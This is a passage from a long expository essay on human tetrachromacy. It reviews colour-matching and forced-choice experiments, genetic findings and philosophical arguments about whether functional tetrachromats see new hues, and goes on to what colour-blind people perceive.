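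The standard clinical version of the test has a similar problem. On it, carriers as a group accepted a wider range of mixtures than other women, which usually indicates poor colour discrimination. Jordan and Mollon suggest that a woman who finds every match slightly wrong might accept several that look about equally wrong, rather than reject them all. They imagine a species of dichromats with a few trichromatic females. The dichromats would test colour vision by having people match white with a mixture of red and blue, and might well diagnose the trichromats as defective.

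Jordan and Mollon also asked the women to match two lights, a task with a more precise prediction. One light was a mixture of green and orange (546 and 600 nanometres), and the other was a mixture of yellow and red (570 and 690 nanometres). Each woman controlled the proportions of both mixtures while a computer kept the two lights equally bright. S cones hardly respond to these wavelengths, so an ordinary trichromat only has to make the ratio of her L and M responses the same for both lights. With two controls and one condition to meet, she can find a series of matches. A functional tetrachromat has two conditions to meet, so she should find only one match.

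The researchers asked for seven matches and encouraged the women to make them different. Only one of the 14 candidates, known as cDA7, set all seven in a small cluster. Another did much the same but completed only three matches. However, cDA7 had not refused the match between orange and the red–green mixture, as a functional tetrachromat should. Her cluster was also well away from the matches that ordinary trichromats make. This is odd because two lights that excite each of four cone types equally also excite any three of them equally, so ordinary trichromats should accept a functional tetrachromat's match if three of her cone types are like theirs.

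### Picking out the odd light

Jordan and Mollon later argued that researchers should not rely on asking women whether two lights look alike. In a *forced-choice* test, the participant sees several lights and has to say which one is different. One answer is always correct, so being fussy doesn't help, and someone who sees no difference can only guess.

Jordan and colleagues took this approach in 2010. They recruited 24 carriers of deuteranomaly (a shifted M pigment), 7 carriers of protanomaly (a shifted L pigment) and 22 men and women as controls. Everyone took the forced-choice test except six of the deuteranomaly carriers.

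On each trial, the participant saw three flashes in the same small disc. Two were orange light at 590 nanometres, and the third was a mixture of red (670 nanometres) and green (546 nanometres). Each flash lasted 150 milliseconds, with gaps of 300 milliseconds between them, and their order varied. The participant pressed a button to identify the mixture. The researchers used ten proportions of red to green and nine brightnesses of orange, making 90 combinations. After practice, each participant saw every combination three times.

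The researchers varied the brightness because people differ in how bright red light looks to them. With a single brightness, a woman might have identified the mixture by its brightness alone. Across the full range, every trichromat should encounter some combinations that matched in both colour and brightness. The researchers also hid the edge of the disc with flickering coloured noise, because the eye focuses red and green light slightly differently, which can produce a fringe that reveals the mixture. Participants wore headphones playing white noise so they could not hear the shutters.

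All the controls and nearly all the carriers slowed down and made mistakes at intermediate proportions of red to green, as expected of trichromats. One carrier of deuteranomaly, known as cDa29, made no mistakes and was about equally fast at every proportion. On average she answered 1.2 seconds after the first flash began, or about a third of a second after the third began. She did just as well two months later.

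Luck can't explain this result. Suppose that she had been unable to tell the lights apart at just 5 of the 90 combinations. She would have had to guess on 15 trials, with a one-in-three chance each time, and the probability of guessing correctly on all of them is

(1/3)¹⁵ ≈ 0.00000007

or about 1 in 14 million. She was also the only carrier in the study who refused every match on the clinical instrument.

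A patchy retina is harder to rule out. cDa29 could have relied on whichever patches showed a difference, but the disc should then have looked blotchy, and she said it did not when the researchers asked. Jordan and Mollon classify her as a strong tetrachromat, but they depend on her description to rule out a patchy retina.

### Fifteen painted discs

Men with deuteranomaly can distinguish some colours that look the same to people with normal colour vision, although they confuse others that those people can tell apart. For another test based on this, Jordan and colleagues painted 15 discs, some with mixtures of cobalt blue and cadmium yellow and the rest with mixtures of ultramarine and yellow oxide. Under an amber lamp, some discs from one set should match discs from the other for someone with normal colour vision but look different to a deuteranomalous man.

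Participants rated how different the discs in each of the 105 possible pairs looked, on a scale from 0 to 10. A computer program then used each participant's ratings to arrange the discs on a map, placing discs further apart if the participant had rated them more different (*multidimensional scaling*). If the participant could tell the two sets apart, the map needed an extra dimension, corresponding to the comparison between L cones and cones with the hybrid pigment.

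The researchers gave this test to nine carriers of deuteranomaly, chosen because their sons were good at matching colours, which suggests well-spaced pigments. Four of the nine carriers, six of ten deuteranomalous sons and none of 16 controls showed the extra dimension. The family of cDa29 fits the theory especially well. Her two deuteranomalous sons separated the sets of discs, while her son with normal colour vision did not. Her map had both the normal dimension and the anomalous one, so she could make the distinctions that each kind of son could make.

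The evidence for the other three carriers is weaker because they made the usual mistakes in the three-flash test. Jordan and colleagues also compared each map with several predicted dimensions, and they acknowledge that correcting for these multiple comparisons would leave fewer carriers with an extra dimension. Another limitation is that the discs have fixed colours, and the researchers calculated which ones should match for a standard observer. A woman whose M or L pigment differs slightly from the standard might see a difference between supposedly matching discs with only three cone types. The flash test avoids this problem because it covers a wide range of mixtures, including the one that matches for her.

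### Why spacing doesn't predict who succeeds

Genetic analysis supports the results for cDa29. The researchers worked out her pigment genes from her sons' X chromosomes and confirmed them in her own DNA. Her M, hybrid and L pigments peak at about 530, 545 and 557 nanometres. Another set of laboratory measurements gives 532, 551 and 563, but the hybrid and L peaks are 12 nanometres apart either way.

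Good spacing should help, but it does not reliably predict who will succeed. Jordan and colleagues discuss four women who took both tests:

| Woman | Distance between hybrid and L peaks | Extra dimension with painted discs | Three flashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| cDa29 | 12 nm | Yes | No errors |
| cDa50 | 12 nm | Yes | Usual errors |
| cDa15 | 11 nm | No | Usual errors |
| cDa20 | 4 nm | Yes | Usual errors |

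The balance of cone types may explain some of the variation. In an earlier experiment, cDa29 needed less red than most people to make red and green equally bright, which suggests that she has unusually many L cones and few M cones. The usual signal from the difference between L and M cones would then be weaker and less likely to mask the new one. Her L gene also has a substitution that could affect the concentration of pigment in some of her cones, so that may be unusual too. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers looked for them after they knew that she had succeeded. She was the only one who did, so almost anything unusual about her eyes could look like the reason.

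### Counting bands in a spectrum

Kimberly Jameson, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, has concentrated on the much larger group of women with two versions of the normal L pigment. She and her colleagues argue that small patches of light are too simple to reveal everything an extra cone type might add to ordinary vision. In 2001 her group projected a spectrum onto a screen covered with tracing paper and asked people to mark the edges of every band of colour they saw.

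Jordan and Mollon report in their 2019 review that the 23 women classified as having two versions of the L pigment drew an average of 10 bands, compared with 7.6 for other women.

In *Re-assessing Perceptual Diagnostics for Observers with Diverse Retinal Photopigment Genotypes*, Jameson, Bimler and Wasserman later listed each woman's results, using a newer genetic test that examined the L and M genes separately. Six of the 21 women with two versions of a pigment gene drew more bands than any of the 17 women without. The other 15 drew between 6 and 12, within the comparison group's range of 6 to 12.5.

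A fourth cone type doesn't convincingly explain the difference in averages. According to the newer genetic test, seven of the women had two versions of the M gene and only one of the L gene. They drew 10 bands on average, almost the same as the women with two versions of the L gene, even though variation in the M gene affects a cone's sensitivity less than variation in the L gene does.

Eleven of the 39 women had only the serine version of the M gene, which is puzzling. About 9 per cent of Caucasian men have this version, so fewer than 1 in 100 women (0.09²) should have only that version. The figure for Caucasians may not apply to students in San Diego, and the researchers had recruited some women because colour deficiency ran in their families. The test may also have sometimes confused the L and M genes, which are 98 per cent identical.

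The task is also a poor test of how many dimensions a person's colour vision has. Neighbouring parts of a spectrum already look different to a trichromat, so the number of bands depends partly on how finely a person chooses to divide it. In da Fonseca and Samengo's model, a fourth cone type between M and L hardly helped to distinguish neighbouring wavelengths, and one much closer to L should help even less. The dividing lines may also affect the count. Jordan and Mollon cite an experiment in which people with normal colour vision went from seeing 7 bands to 25 or 30 as the number of lines increased. The bands also differ in brightness, and carriers may differ from other women in how bright each part of the spectrum looks.

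The same women took a standard test in which people sort 85 coloured caps by hue. Averaging the individual scores gives about 51 error points for women with two versions of a gene and 58 for the others, a small difference given that individual scores ran from 12 to 192. Jameson and colleagues argue that such tests can detect poor colour vision but not unusually good colour vision. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the number of bands a woman sees measures how many dimensions her colour vision has.

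### Tests of Concetta Antico

The best-known candidate from this research is the painter Concetta Antico, who has two versions of the normal L pigment. In *Art, interpersonal comparisons of color experience, and potential tetrachromacy*, Jameson, Winkler and Goldfarb compared her with three other women. One was a painter with genes for three cone types. The other two were not artists, and one had genes for four.

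The researchers used an illusion of movement to measure how bright each colour looked. Coloured and grey patches flickered in a ring on a computer screen. If the coloured patches looked darker than the grey ones, the ring seemed to turn in one direction, and if they looked brighter, it seemed to turn in the other. When the direction was ambiguous, the colour and the grey looked equally bright. The full set of experiments covered 20 colours and required about 7,000 judgements from each person.

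Antico's brightness settings differed from the others', most clearly for reddish colours, in dim conditions and against a coloured background. Jameson and colleagues attribute the differences to a combination of her genes and her artistic training, and say the results support this "unambiguously".

The study had only one woman in each category, so any difference between Antico and the others could come from her genes, her training or something else about her. The researchers based their estimate of normal variation on only two women. They also chose the coloured background to suit Antico's presumed extra pigment, and suggest this may be why the other woman with four-cone genes did not give similar results. An amateur artist they recruited as another three-cone comparison turned out to have genes for four cone types.

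The main problem is that the test measures brightness, and a larger group would not solve this. Among people with three cone types, how bright a red looks depends partly on their ratio of L to M cones, which varies widely. Unusual brightness settings are therefore weak evidence of a fourth cone type, and they do not show whether someone's colour vision has a fourth dimension.

Jameson and colleagues also point to the lavenders, roses and oranges that Antico paints in shadows. She says she paints what she sees, and the added colours resemble those for which her brightness settings were unusual. But if she mixed a paint that matched a shadow exactly, the paint and the shadow would have the same effect on each of her four cone types. They would also have the same effect on an ordinary viewer's three types, assuming those are the same as three of hers, so the paint would match the shadow for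 that viewer too. Real paints may not allow a perfect match, but colours that look exaggerated to other people could just as well be a matter of style.

Training could still matter, as it did for the mice that learned to use a human pigment. In Popular Mechanics' *You may have a superpower that lets you see an invisible world* (2025), Jameson suggests that tetrachromacy might develop in women who have the genes and find the extra signal relevant to their lives. She compares them to Mozart, who might never have become a great composer if he had been raised by goatherds. To test this, researchers would need to compare many artists and non-artists with the same pigment genes on a forced-choice colour test.

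### Screens and four-ink prints

An ordinary screen is unsuitable for detecting a fourth dimension of colour vision because it mixes all its colours from red, green and blue light. In the earlier example, a mixture of green and red light matched an orange light for the M and L cones but not for the fourth type. A screen with those green and red lights could show the mixture but couldn't reproduce the orange for all three cone types, because changing the amount of green or red to suit the fourth type would also change the M or L response. Adding blue light doesn't help, because it provides one more quantity to adjust but the S cones add one more response to match. Two colours on the screen that produce the same responses in a trichromat's cones are physically the same light, so a functional tetrachromat can't tell them apart either.

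BBC Science Focus' *What is tetrachromacy and how do I know if I've got it?* correctly warns that online tests are unreliable, but it wrongly calls a genetic test definitive. One woman tested, cDa15, had genes for well-spaced cone pigments but still performed like a trichromat.

Printed colours can avoid the problem, because different inks can reflect different spectra that look the same to a trichromat. Lee, Jennings and colleagues (2024), in *Theory of Human Tetrachromatic Color Experience and Printing*, worked out the four ideal inks for a human tetrachromat, equivalent to the cyan, magenta and yellow of ordinary printing. They built a prototype using fountain-pen inks and an inkjet printer that passes over the page several times. They also made prototype four-dimensional versions of two colour-vision tests, one in which people arrange samples by hue and one with patterned plates like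 those used to screen for colour blindness.

Such prints could screen many women quickly. But, like the paints on the discs, inks that look the same to a standard trichromat may look slightly different to a trichromat with unusual pigments, so anyone who passed would still need a test with adjustable lights.

Lee and colleagues suspect that many women have richer colour vision without knowing it, because their surroundings contain too few colours that would reveal it. If so, the prints might simply show these women what they can already see. However, in the simulation by Kotani and Ng, extra colours taken from Lee and colleagues' theory were not enough for a human fourth cone type. Some women might therefore need training as well as better test materials. As far as is publicly known, the prints have not yet led to the discovery of another functional tetrachromat.

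### How many functional tetrachromats there may be

No large survey has given a random sample of women a suitable test, so any estimate is very uncertain. One of the 18 carriers of deuteranomaly succeeded in the test with three flashes, and such carriers make up about 10 per cent of women. Taken at face value, this gives

0.10 × 1/18 ≈ 0.0056

or about 1 woman in 180. But one success in 18 is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere between 0.14 and 27 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence interval), so the answer could be anything from 1 woman in 7,000 to 1 in 37.

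Jordan and Mollon estimate that only 1 in 80 carriers of anomalous trichromacy has the ideal spacing. Carriers make up about 12 per cent of women, so this gives a lower figure of about 1 woman in 670. If functional tetrachromacy requires this spacing, it must be even rarer, because cDa50 also has the spacing but made the usual errors.

The studies may have missed the best candidates. Researchers usually find carriers through sons who know their colour vision is poor, which tends to leave out carriers whose sons have the mildest anomalies. One of the deuteranomalous sons of cDa29 matched colours so precisely that his matching range on the clinical instrument was zero.

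La Nación's *Tetracromatismo* (July 2026) still treated it as an open question whether tetrachromacy is real or an illusion. The results for cDa29 are strong evidence that it is real. Women with four cone types are common, but the evidence that any of them are functional tetrachromats comes largely from this one thoroughly tested woman.

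## Whether functional tetrachromats see new hues or finer shades

The mixture of red and green light must have looked different from pure orange to cDa29, since she picked it out every time, but her results don't show what the difference looked like. Jordan and colleagues report asking her only one question about appearance, which was whether the disc seemed patchy. According to Discover's *The Humans With Super Human Vision*, she cannot describe how her colours compare with ours, any more than we can describe red to a dichromat. Newall attributes this view to Jordan, but the article quotes Jordan only as saying that she would love to see what cDa29 sees. The article also makes the different suggestion that each familiar hue may split into a hundred subtler shades for a tetrachromat.

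### Three possibilities

In *Novel Colour Experiences and Their Implications*, the philosopher Macpherson compares trichromats to colour-blind people. On the traditional view, a red–green colour-blind person sees blues and yellows but no reds or greens. Trichromats might similarly be unable to see at least one hue that tetrachromats see.

The alternative, from the philosophers Byrne and Hilbert, is that a red–green colour-blind person looking at a lemon sees it only as *yellowish*. They think this leaves open whether it is lime, yellow or orange, much as the word "red" leaves open whether something is scarlet or crimson. When people with ordinary colour vision see orange, their experience might likewise leave open differences that a tetrachromat can see. An advantage of this view, Macpherson points out, is that nobody has to be wrong about the colours of things, because a less specific description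 can still be true.

Newall understands this alternative as finer shades of familiar colours. For example, two orange paints might look identical to us, while a tetrachromat sees one as slightly yellower. But Byrne and Hilbert's own example is lime and orange, which differ in greenness and redness. On their view, a red–green colour-blind person doesn't see these qualities at all. Seeing more specific colours can therefore mean seeing new hues, depending on whether the extra colours fit among the ones we know.

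A third possibility is that every colour a tetrachromat sees differs from ours. This follows if how a colour looks depends on its relations to all other colours, because a fourth dimension would change those relations. A trichromat's most saturated hues form a ring, from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. Lee and colleagues calculated that a human tetrachromat's would cover a sphere. Rostami (2026), in *The ecological collapse of color*, tested the general pattern with measured cone sensitivities and found a ring for humans and honeybees and a sphere for three birds with four cone types. Every path from yellow to blue on the ring passes through red or green, but the sphere also has paths through hues that trichromats don't have.

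However, a ring can also be the equator of a sphere, so new hues could lie on either side of it without changing the distances between red, yellow, green and blue. A tetrachromat's yellow would have to differ from ours only if yellow's identity also depended on its relations to the new hues. Newall leaves this open and argues only that tetrachromats see at least one new hue.

### Newall's argument

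Newall bases his argument on cDa29's failure to match orange light at 590 nanometres. It has five steps:

1. As the proportion of green light in a red–green mixture increases, its appearance changes smoothly from red through orange and yellow to green.
2. The series has no gaps, so it contains every orange between red and yellow, including shades too similar for a trichromat to tell apart.
3. No mixture in the series looks to cDa29 like the pure orange light.
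4. The colour she sees in the pure light is therefore not in the series.
5. Since it doesn't fit among the familiar oranges, it must contain a new hue, laid over them as red is laid over yellow in our orange.

This is a good argument against the simplest version of the view that tetrachromats see finer shades. If cDa29 only divided the familiar oranges more finely than trichromats do, one of the mixtures would still match. The model by da Fonseca and Samengo also gives no reason to expect finer divisions.

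The third step goes slightly beyond the evidence. The test with three flashes used ten proportions of red to green, so a trichromat with exceptionally fine color discrimination might have had a match that fell between two of them. Her other results make that unlikely.

The fifth step is much weaker, because colours can also differ in lightness and saturation. The researchers varied the brightness of the orange light, so lightness alone can't explain her results, but they did not vary saturation in the same way.

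### A paler orange

The same reasoning would give the wrong answer for trichromats. Mixtures of blue and green light pass through every hue between blue and green, but none of them matches a pure turquoise light, because they are all less saturated. The turquoise light still has the same hue as one of the mixtures.

Trichromats don't have this problem with orange because, in that part of the spectrum, a mixture of two wavelengths can look as saturated as a wavelength between them. Pure wavelengths there lie almost on a straight line in a trichromat's colour space, so their mixtures fall almost on the same line. In planning their 1993 experiment, Jordan and Mollon supposed that the line might be curved for a tetrachromat. Mixtures would then lie off the curve, and she might see them as paler oranges.

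The invented cone responses from the earlier example show how this could happen. The orange light and its usual match excite the M and L cones equally, but they produce responses of 7 and 5.5 in the fourth type. Suppose that a woman's fourth cones feed into her existing blue–yellow channel, where they oppose the S cones. Neither light excites the S cones, so the channel's signals are:

Orange: 7 − 0 = 7

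Mixture: 5.5 − 0 = 5.5

She could always tell these lights apart, but the mixture might just look like a pinker or paler orange, because it has less yellow in it. If an experimenter added enough violet light to the orange to produce an S response of 1.5, the orange's signal would fall to 7 − 1.5 = 5.5 and the two lights would match, ignoring the violet light's smaller effect on the other cones.

This woman could pass the three-flash test with four cone types but only three independent signals. Jordan and Mollon similarly noted that, strictly, they had shown only that cDA7, the best candidate in 1993, behaved like a trichromat in a part of the spectrum where other people behave like dichromats. The same is true of cDa29 in the three-flash test. Her ratings of the painted discs don't settle the matter either. They produced a map with two colour dimensions, while the controls' maps had at most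 one, but ordinary colour space also has two.

Newall says that no known physiological model would let a tetrachromat make finer distinctions using only familiar hues, but this arrangement would. There is no evidence that cDa29's cones are connected this way, and the midget cells, which compare each cone with its neighbours, could more naturally give her a separate fourth signal. To exclude the arrangement, researchers would need to test her with lights that also excite the S cones.

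### Whether a fourth dimension needs a new hue

If cDa29 has four independent signals, and all of them affect how colours look to her, the case for a new hue is stronger. Hue, saturation and lightness give only three dimensions. Four signals can't vary smoothly and independently within those dimensions without some different combinations looking the same, so something else in her experience must vary.

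Macpherson considers whether tetrachromats might see an extra quality that isn't a colour. She replies that we should call the quality a colour if it looks uniform, seems to belong to a surface, and can vary in lightness and saturation. That is reasonable, but nobody knows whether cDa29's extra quality meets these conditions. Newall argues that cDa29 would have remarked on anything stranger than colour, and notes that she described what she saw as smooth. But a faint glow or sheen could also look smooth, and she might not have mentioned it unless asked.

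Newall also argues from opponent channels. Dichromats have one chromatic channel and two elementary hues, while trichromats have two channels and four hues, so he concludes that a tetrachromat with a third channel should have six. This relies on each channel producing a pair of hues, but the early opponent channels don't match red and green or yellow and blue. Newall acknowledges this, quoting the vision scientist Arne Valberg as saying that the cells responsible for a unique hue, if there are any, must be at a later stage. He still maintains that the early channels determine which hues are elementary.

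The number of channels limits how many independent differences the brain can receive, but it doesn't determine which colours look unmixed. Macpherson argues more generally that opponent processing may explain how colours are related, but an entirely different set of qualities with the same relations would fit the physiology equally well. So a new channel could add a dimension to someone's colour space, but we couldn't infer from that what the new colours would look like.

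The sparse-coding model of Belsten and colleagues offers another way to count basic colours. It represents each basic colour as an arrow that can't be reversed, so reaching every point takes at least four arrows in three dimensions and five in four dimensions. If black, white and the four familiar hues all stay within the old three dimensions, a tetrachromat needs at least two new arrows, one for each direction along the fourth. This agrees with Newall's pair of new hues. But six arrows can also cover four dimensions if some of the old ones change direction. She would then have six basic colours, but some would differ from ours.

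The number of dimensions sets only the minimum number of arrows. For ordinary human vision, Belsten and colleagues found that four could be enough: red, yellow-green, a bluish black and a bluish white. A person might therefore have a new dimension of colour without having a new hue that looked pure, because every colour along that dimension might look mixed.

Newall mentions that a fourth cone type might create several new channels, and so a wider range of new colours. But four cone types can provide at most four independent signals. If one carries light and dark, only three are left for colour, and any further channels would repeat information already in those four.

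In *Color for Philosophers*, the philosopher C. L. Hardin imagined a "visual superwoman" with three chromatic channels, two like ours and one extra. She uses our colour words as well as we do but pities us for what we can't see, which shows why we can learn so little from a tetrachromat's ordinary vocabulary. In 2014, Hardin considered whether cDa29 was such a woman and answered "Probably not", adding that nobody had asked her about the quality of her experience. He was right that nobody had asked, but that is a reason for uncertainty rather than for thinking she lacks new hues.

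### Ordinary words for unusual colours

Jordan and Mollon recorded what four of the women who refused matches in 1993 said about the mixture. One wanted to add "more orange to the mixture, not red". Another called it "the wrong kind of orange". A third said it needed more yellow and looked rather pink when she added red. The fourth said a small movement of the joystick changed the mixture from too green to pink, without making it orange.

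Newall finds these remarks hard to explain if the women saw the same colours as trichromats, who can get any orange by changing the proportions of red and green. He suggests that the women learned the word "orange" for a different sensation. Children learn the word from fruit, paint and rainbows, which Newall says send orange wavelengths to the eye, close to those that excite the fourth cone type most. The laboratory mixture contained only red and green light, so it would seem wrong to the women if they used "orange" for a look that included a new hue.

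Newall oversimplifies the light from fruit and paint, which usually covers a broad band that includes red. His explanation still works if that band includes the wavelengths missing from the mixture. But the women's remarks also fit a difference in saturation. Two of them mentioned pink, which is a pale red. If the mixtures became paler between green and red, the series could go from green to pink without passing through a strong orange. The woman who wanted more orange might have wanted a more saturated orange. A new hue could have prompted the same remarks, since the women had only familiar words for it, but the remarks give no reason to prefer that explanation. None of the four women had passed a forced-choice test.

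The painter Antico says she sees lilacs, lavenders, violets and emeralds where other people see grey. The writer and photographer Maureen Seaberg says she once saw "forty shades in a single blade of grass", including emerald, jade and malachite. Both women use ordinary colour words and seem satisfied with them, which at first suggests that they see finer shades rather than new hues.

Newall gives them the same reply: they learned those words from the same objects as everyone else, but for different sensations. He adds that if each familiar green could have ten degrees of a new tint, Seaberg would see ten times as many greens. That is true, but ten finer steps in saturation would have the same effect. Discover's estimate of 100 million colours has a similar weakness. It assumes 100 levels for each cone type, which gives 100³ = 1 million colours for a trichromat and 100⁴ = 100 million for a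 tetrachromat. This treats the cones as if their responses didn't overlap, and the total doesn't show how the extra colours look.

Newall's reply shows that a woman could see new hues and still describe them in ordinary words. But her descriptions aren't evidence that she sees new hues, because she would use the same words if she saw only familiar colours. Newall therefore gives other reasons. One is that Antico, Seaberg and a participant in the 1993 study known as Mrs M all complain about colour clashes that other people don't notice. Antico, for instance, objects to people wearing red shoes with a red dress. Newall thinks that small differences between familiar colours would look awkward, but that only highly saturated new hues could clash so badly.

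But two dyes that match for most people may not match for someone whose three cone types have slightly unusual sensitivities. How much a mismatch bothers someone also depends on taste. Strong new hues are probably rare in nature. Rostami compared how widely natural colours spread in different directions with how widely they could spread given an animal's receptors. The average ratio was 0.79 for species with three cone types and 0.68 for those with four. If a woman's fourth cone overlaps heavily with M and L, her new hues might usually be faint tints. Manufactured dyes could produce stronger ones, so this doesn't rule out Newall's explanation of the clashing clothes.

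Jordan's and Jameson's groups looked for different genes, which weakens Newall's further claim that it would be a strange coincidence if they had found different kinds of tetrachromat using the same genetic tests. Jordan's group studied carriers of anomalous trichromacy, whereas Antico has two versions of the normal L pigment. Antico's published tests measured brightness, and Newall cites only a genetic test for Seaberg. Their descriptions may simply reflect the close attention of two people who work with images.

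Antico's account of her teaching supports this. She says that when students don't see a colour, she asks them to look more closely, and their paintings become richer once they see it. If seeing those colours required a fourth cone type, looking more closely wouldn't help most of her students.

Faithful paintings can't show trichromats the new hues either, as Jordan and Mollon point out in their 2019 review. Newall suggests that Antico may translate differences we can't see into ones we can. Newall's best example is *A Tetrachromat Moon* (2014), which shows a pale blue halo inside an orange-brown ring. But he can see the blue in real halos, with difficulty, and he notes that photographs can show it clearly. The painting therefore shows a colour that trichromats can see but often overlook.

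A tetrachromat's painting of a rainbow might reveal more, because even if she couldn't show a new hue, she could show where an extra band began and ended. The rainbow-coloured auras painted by Evelyn De Morgan (1855–1919) have unusually complex banding, which leads Newall to speculate that she was a tetrachromat. Artists have many reasons to add bands, though, so this is very weak evidence.

### What to ask cDa29

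Researchers could ask cDa29 to compare the orange light with the closest red–green mixture. This would be more useful than asking her to name the light, because she would probably call it orange. She could adjust the brightness of both lights, then add small amounts of violet or white to either one. If this produced a match, saturation or some other familiar difference would explain why she had refused the earlier matches. If she has four independent signals, no such addition should produce a match, because neither the red nor the green light can match the added S response.

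She could also rate how much red, yellow, green and blue she saw in each light, and how saturated and bright each looked. Abramov and colleagues used a similar method for hue. She would also need an option for anything those words left out. If she rated the two lights the same on every familiar scale but still said they differed in colour, that would be good evidence of a new hue. The experimenters wouldn't need to know whether her "red" meant the same as theirs, because they would compare her ratings only with each other.

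A new hue should also appear in more than one colour, as redness appears in orange, purple and pink. The four-ink printer built by Lee and colleagues could produce pairs of oranges, greens and greys that look alike to trichromats but differ for someone with her cones. The experimenters could teach her a made-up word using a few oranges, then ask whether it applied to any of the greens and greys. If she used it consistently for the samples that excited her fourth cone type in the same way, they could ask her to find one with the new hue but no red, yellow, green or blue. Newall accepts that there may be no such sample, because a new hue might appear only as a tint of other colours.

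None of this would show whether *all* her colours differ from ours, because she has never seen as a trichromat. An adult who gained a fourth cone type could compare their new experience with the old one. Newall suggests adding the cone type with gene therapy like that given to the squirrel monkeys. If new hues appeared but lemons looked just as the person remembered them, that would count against the view that every quality depends on the whole colour space. But their memory of yellow might have changed along with their vision.

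## What colour-blind and blind people know of colours they have not seen

A trichromat who tries to imagine a tetrachromat's extra hue cannot check the result. Colour-blind people face a similar task when they try to imagine red or green, but researchers can compare them with the majority who see those colours. Colour-blind people have also heard the words for the missing colours all their lives. If they can't imagine red even with this help, trichromats are unlikely to imagine a new hue without it.

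A person who has never seen red might still use the word correctly, for example by calling tomatoes and stop signs red. They might also know which colours resemble which, and place red nearer to orange than to green. And they might be able to imagine how red looks. People can learn the words and the resemblances from conversation, so passing a test of either doesn't show that they can imagine the colour.

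### The standard view of red–green colour blindness

About 2 per cent of men are red–green dichromats, who lack either working L cones or working M cones. On the standard view, they see blues, yellows and greys, but no reds or greens. Byrne and Hilbert (2010), in *How Do Things Look to the Color-Blind?*, call this the *reduction view*, because it implies that dichromats see only part of the ordinary range of colours. On the rival *alien view*, they see hues that no trichromat sees.

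We can't tell which view is right from the colours dichromats confuse. If a red light and a green light look the same to someone, both might look yellow, or grey, or a colour that trichromats have never seen. The usual argument that dichromats see blue and yellow relies on opponent channels. Someone without L or M cones loses the channel that compares the two and keeps only the one that compares S cones with the rest. But that channel doesn't correspond exactly to pure blue and yellow, so the argument supports one remaining dimension of hue better than any particular pair of hues.

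Asking dichromats what colours they see helps less than one might expect. William Pole, a colour-blind professor of civil engineering, examined a circle of 72 hues and reported in 1859 that he saw only yellow, blue and grey. But, as Byrne and Hilbert point out, he would have called lemons yellow however they looked to him. The chemist John Dalton knew the theory of light well, yet he didn't discover his own colour blindness until 1792, when he noticed that a pink geranium looked sky-blue to him by day and red by candlelight.

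Dichromats can also name colours surprisingly well. Byrne and Hilbert describe an experiment in which two men without M cones named 140 coloured chips. One man's answers agreed with a typical trichromat's for 66 per cent of the chips, and the other's for 72 per cent. *What do the colour-blind see?* (Broackes 2009) discusses an experiment by Dorothea Jameson and Leo Hurvich on three people without L cones. Two of them put coloured caps in the confused order typical of their condition, but then named the caps as accurately as a trichromat would. Jameson and Hurvich suggested that the two had called the darker caps red, but both also correctly named a cap that broke this rule. They had some cue to which caps were red, but their success doesn't show whether any cap looked red to them.

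### People with one colour-blind eye

A few people are colour-blind in only one eye, and they seem ideal witnesses because they can compare what each eye sees. The American colour scientist Deane Judd reviewed the published cases in 1948 and relied on ten reports. He concluded that red–green dichromats see only a yellow like that of light at 575 nanometres and a blue like that at 470, and textbooks have repeated this ever since.

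Broackes checked the original reports and found much less support for it. Only five of the ten describe people who supposedly had one dichromatic eye, and three of those five concern the same young man. Three others describe people who lost colour vision through nerve damage or a gunshot wound, which may affect experience quite differently from a missing cone type.

The two scientists who examined the young man disagreed about which hues he saw with his colour-blind eye. Hippel, who supported Hering's theory, reported yellow and blue. Holmgren, who supported a rival theory, reported greenish yellow and violet. When Hippel showed that eye 30 strong colours one at a time, the man called most of the reds red and many of the greens green, and he never confused the two. He did much worse with pale colours. He had learned the words "red" and "green" with a normal eye, so his answers are some evidence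 that the strong colours looked red and green to him, though he might have worked out some of them from lightness.

In another of the five reports, from the 1940s, Sloan and Wollach said their subject saw only blues and yellows with the affected eye. But they tested that eye only with fairly dull coloured papers in four narrow ranges (blues, yellows, blue-greens and purples), so they could not have found out whether the subject could see a vivid red with it.

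Even a perfect comparison between the eyes of someone colour-blind in only one eye might not tell us what other dichromats see. Byrne and Hilbert point out that this person's brain has developed with signals from three cone types and may use the same colour code for both eyes. A lemon could then look pure yellow through the colour-blind eye, although it never looks that way to a person with two colour-blind eyes.

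### Yellowish things and recovered reds

Byrne and Hilbert object to the standard view because it makes dichromats wrong about the colour of almost everything. A satsuma, for example, would look yellow to them though it isn't yellow. Most mammals are dichromats, so they would make the same mistake. Byrne and Hilbert therefore prefer the view that dichromats see a satsuma only as yellowish.

Suppose a trichromat sees the satsuma's hue as 60 per cent yellow and 40 per cent red. On the standard view, a dichromat sees it as 100 per cent yellow. On Byrne and Hilbert's view, the dichromat sees that there is some yellow in it, but not whether there is also any red or green. Trichromats never see yellow in this unspecific way, and any yellow they imagine is slightly reddish, slightly greenish or neither. If Byrne and Hilbert are right, people may be unable to imagine a colour space with one dimension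 fewer than their own, and pictures meant to show how the world looks to colour-blind people are misleading.

Newall disagrees, saying that trichromats see bluishness by itself when they look at greyish blue or at blue glass. But blue glass has a particular hue too, so his examples don't answer the point. Byrne and Hilbert's case is weak where it assumes that an animal's vision can't be wrong most of the time, because a dog that saw every orange thing as yellow could still find its ball.

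Broackes, who has a mild colour deficiency, argues that many dichromats do see red. The classic tests used patches of light only 1 or 2 degrees across, and many dichromats stop confusing red with green when the patches are larger. The colour-blind German physiologist Wilibald Nagel examined 30 dichromats and reported in 1910 that all recognised red with certainty over large areas.

Nagel also wore red filters for half an hour to exhaust his sensation of red. When he took them off, the world looked yellow, blue and grey for about a minute, and he said he had never seen it like that before. If he had always seen only yellow and blue, he should not have noticed a colour disappear. Although this is only one man's report, it is stronger evidence than naming colours correctly, because he was comparing two of his own experiences.

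Somebody with two cone types can get information about the missing dimension in several ways. Rods, or differences between parts of the retina, may act as an extra receptor. Broackes also suggests that people may pick up information by looking at the same object in different lights. Suppose that a person's M cones give 4 units of response to each unit of medium-wavelength light and 1 to each unit of long-wavelength light, and that daylight contains one unit of each. A green paper reflects half of the medium-wavelength light and none of the rest. A red paper reflects a quarter of the medium-wavelength light and all of the long-wavelength light. The responses are:

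Green paper: 4 × 0.5 = 2

Red paper: (4 × 0.25) + 1 = 2

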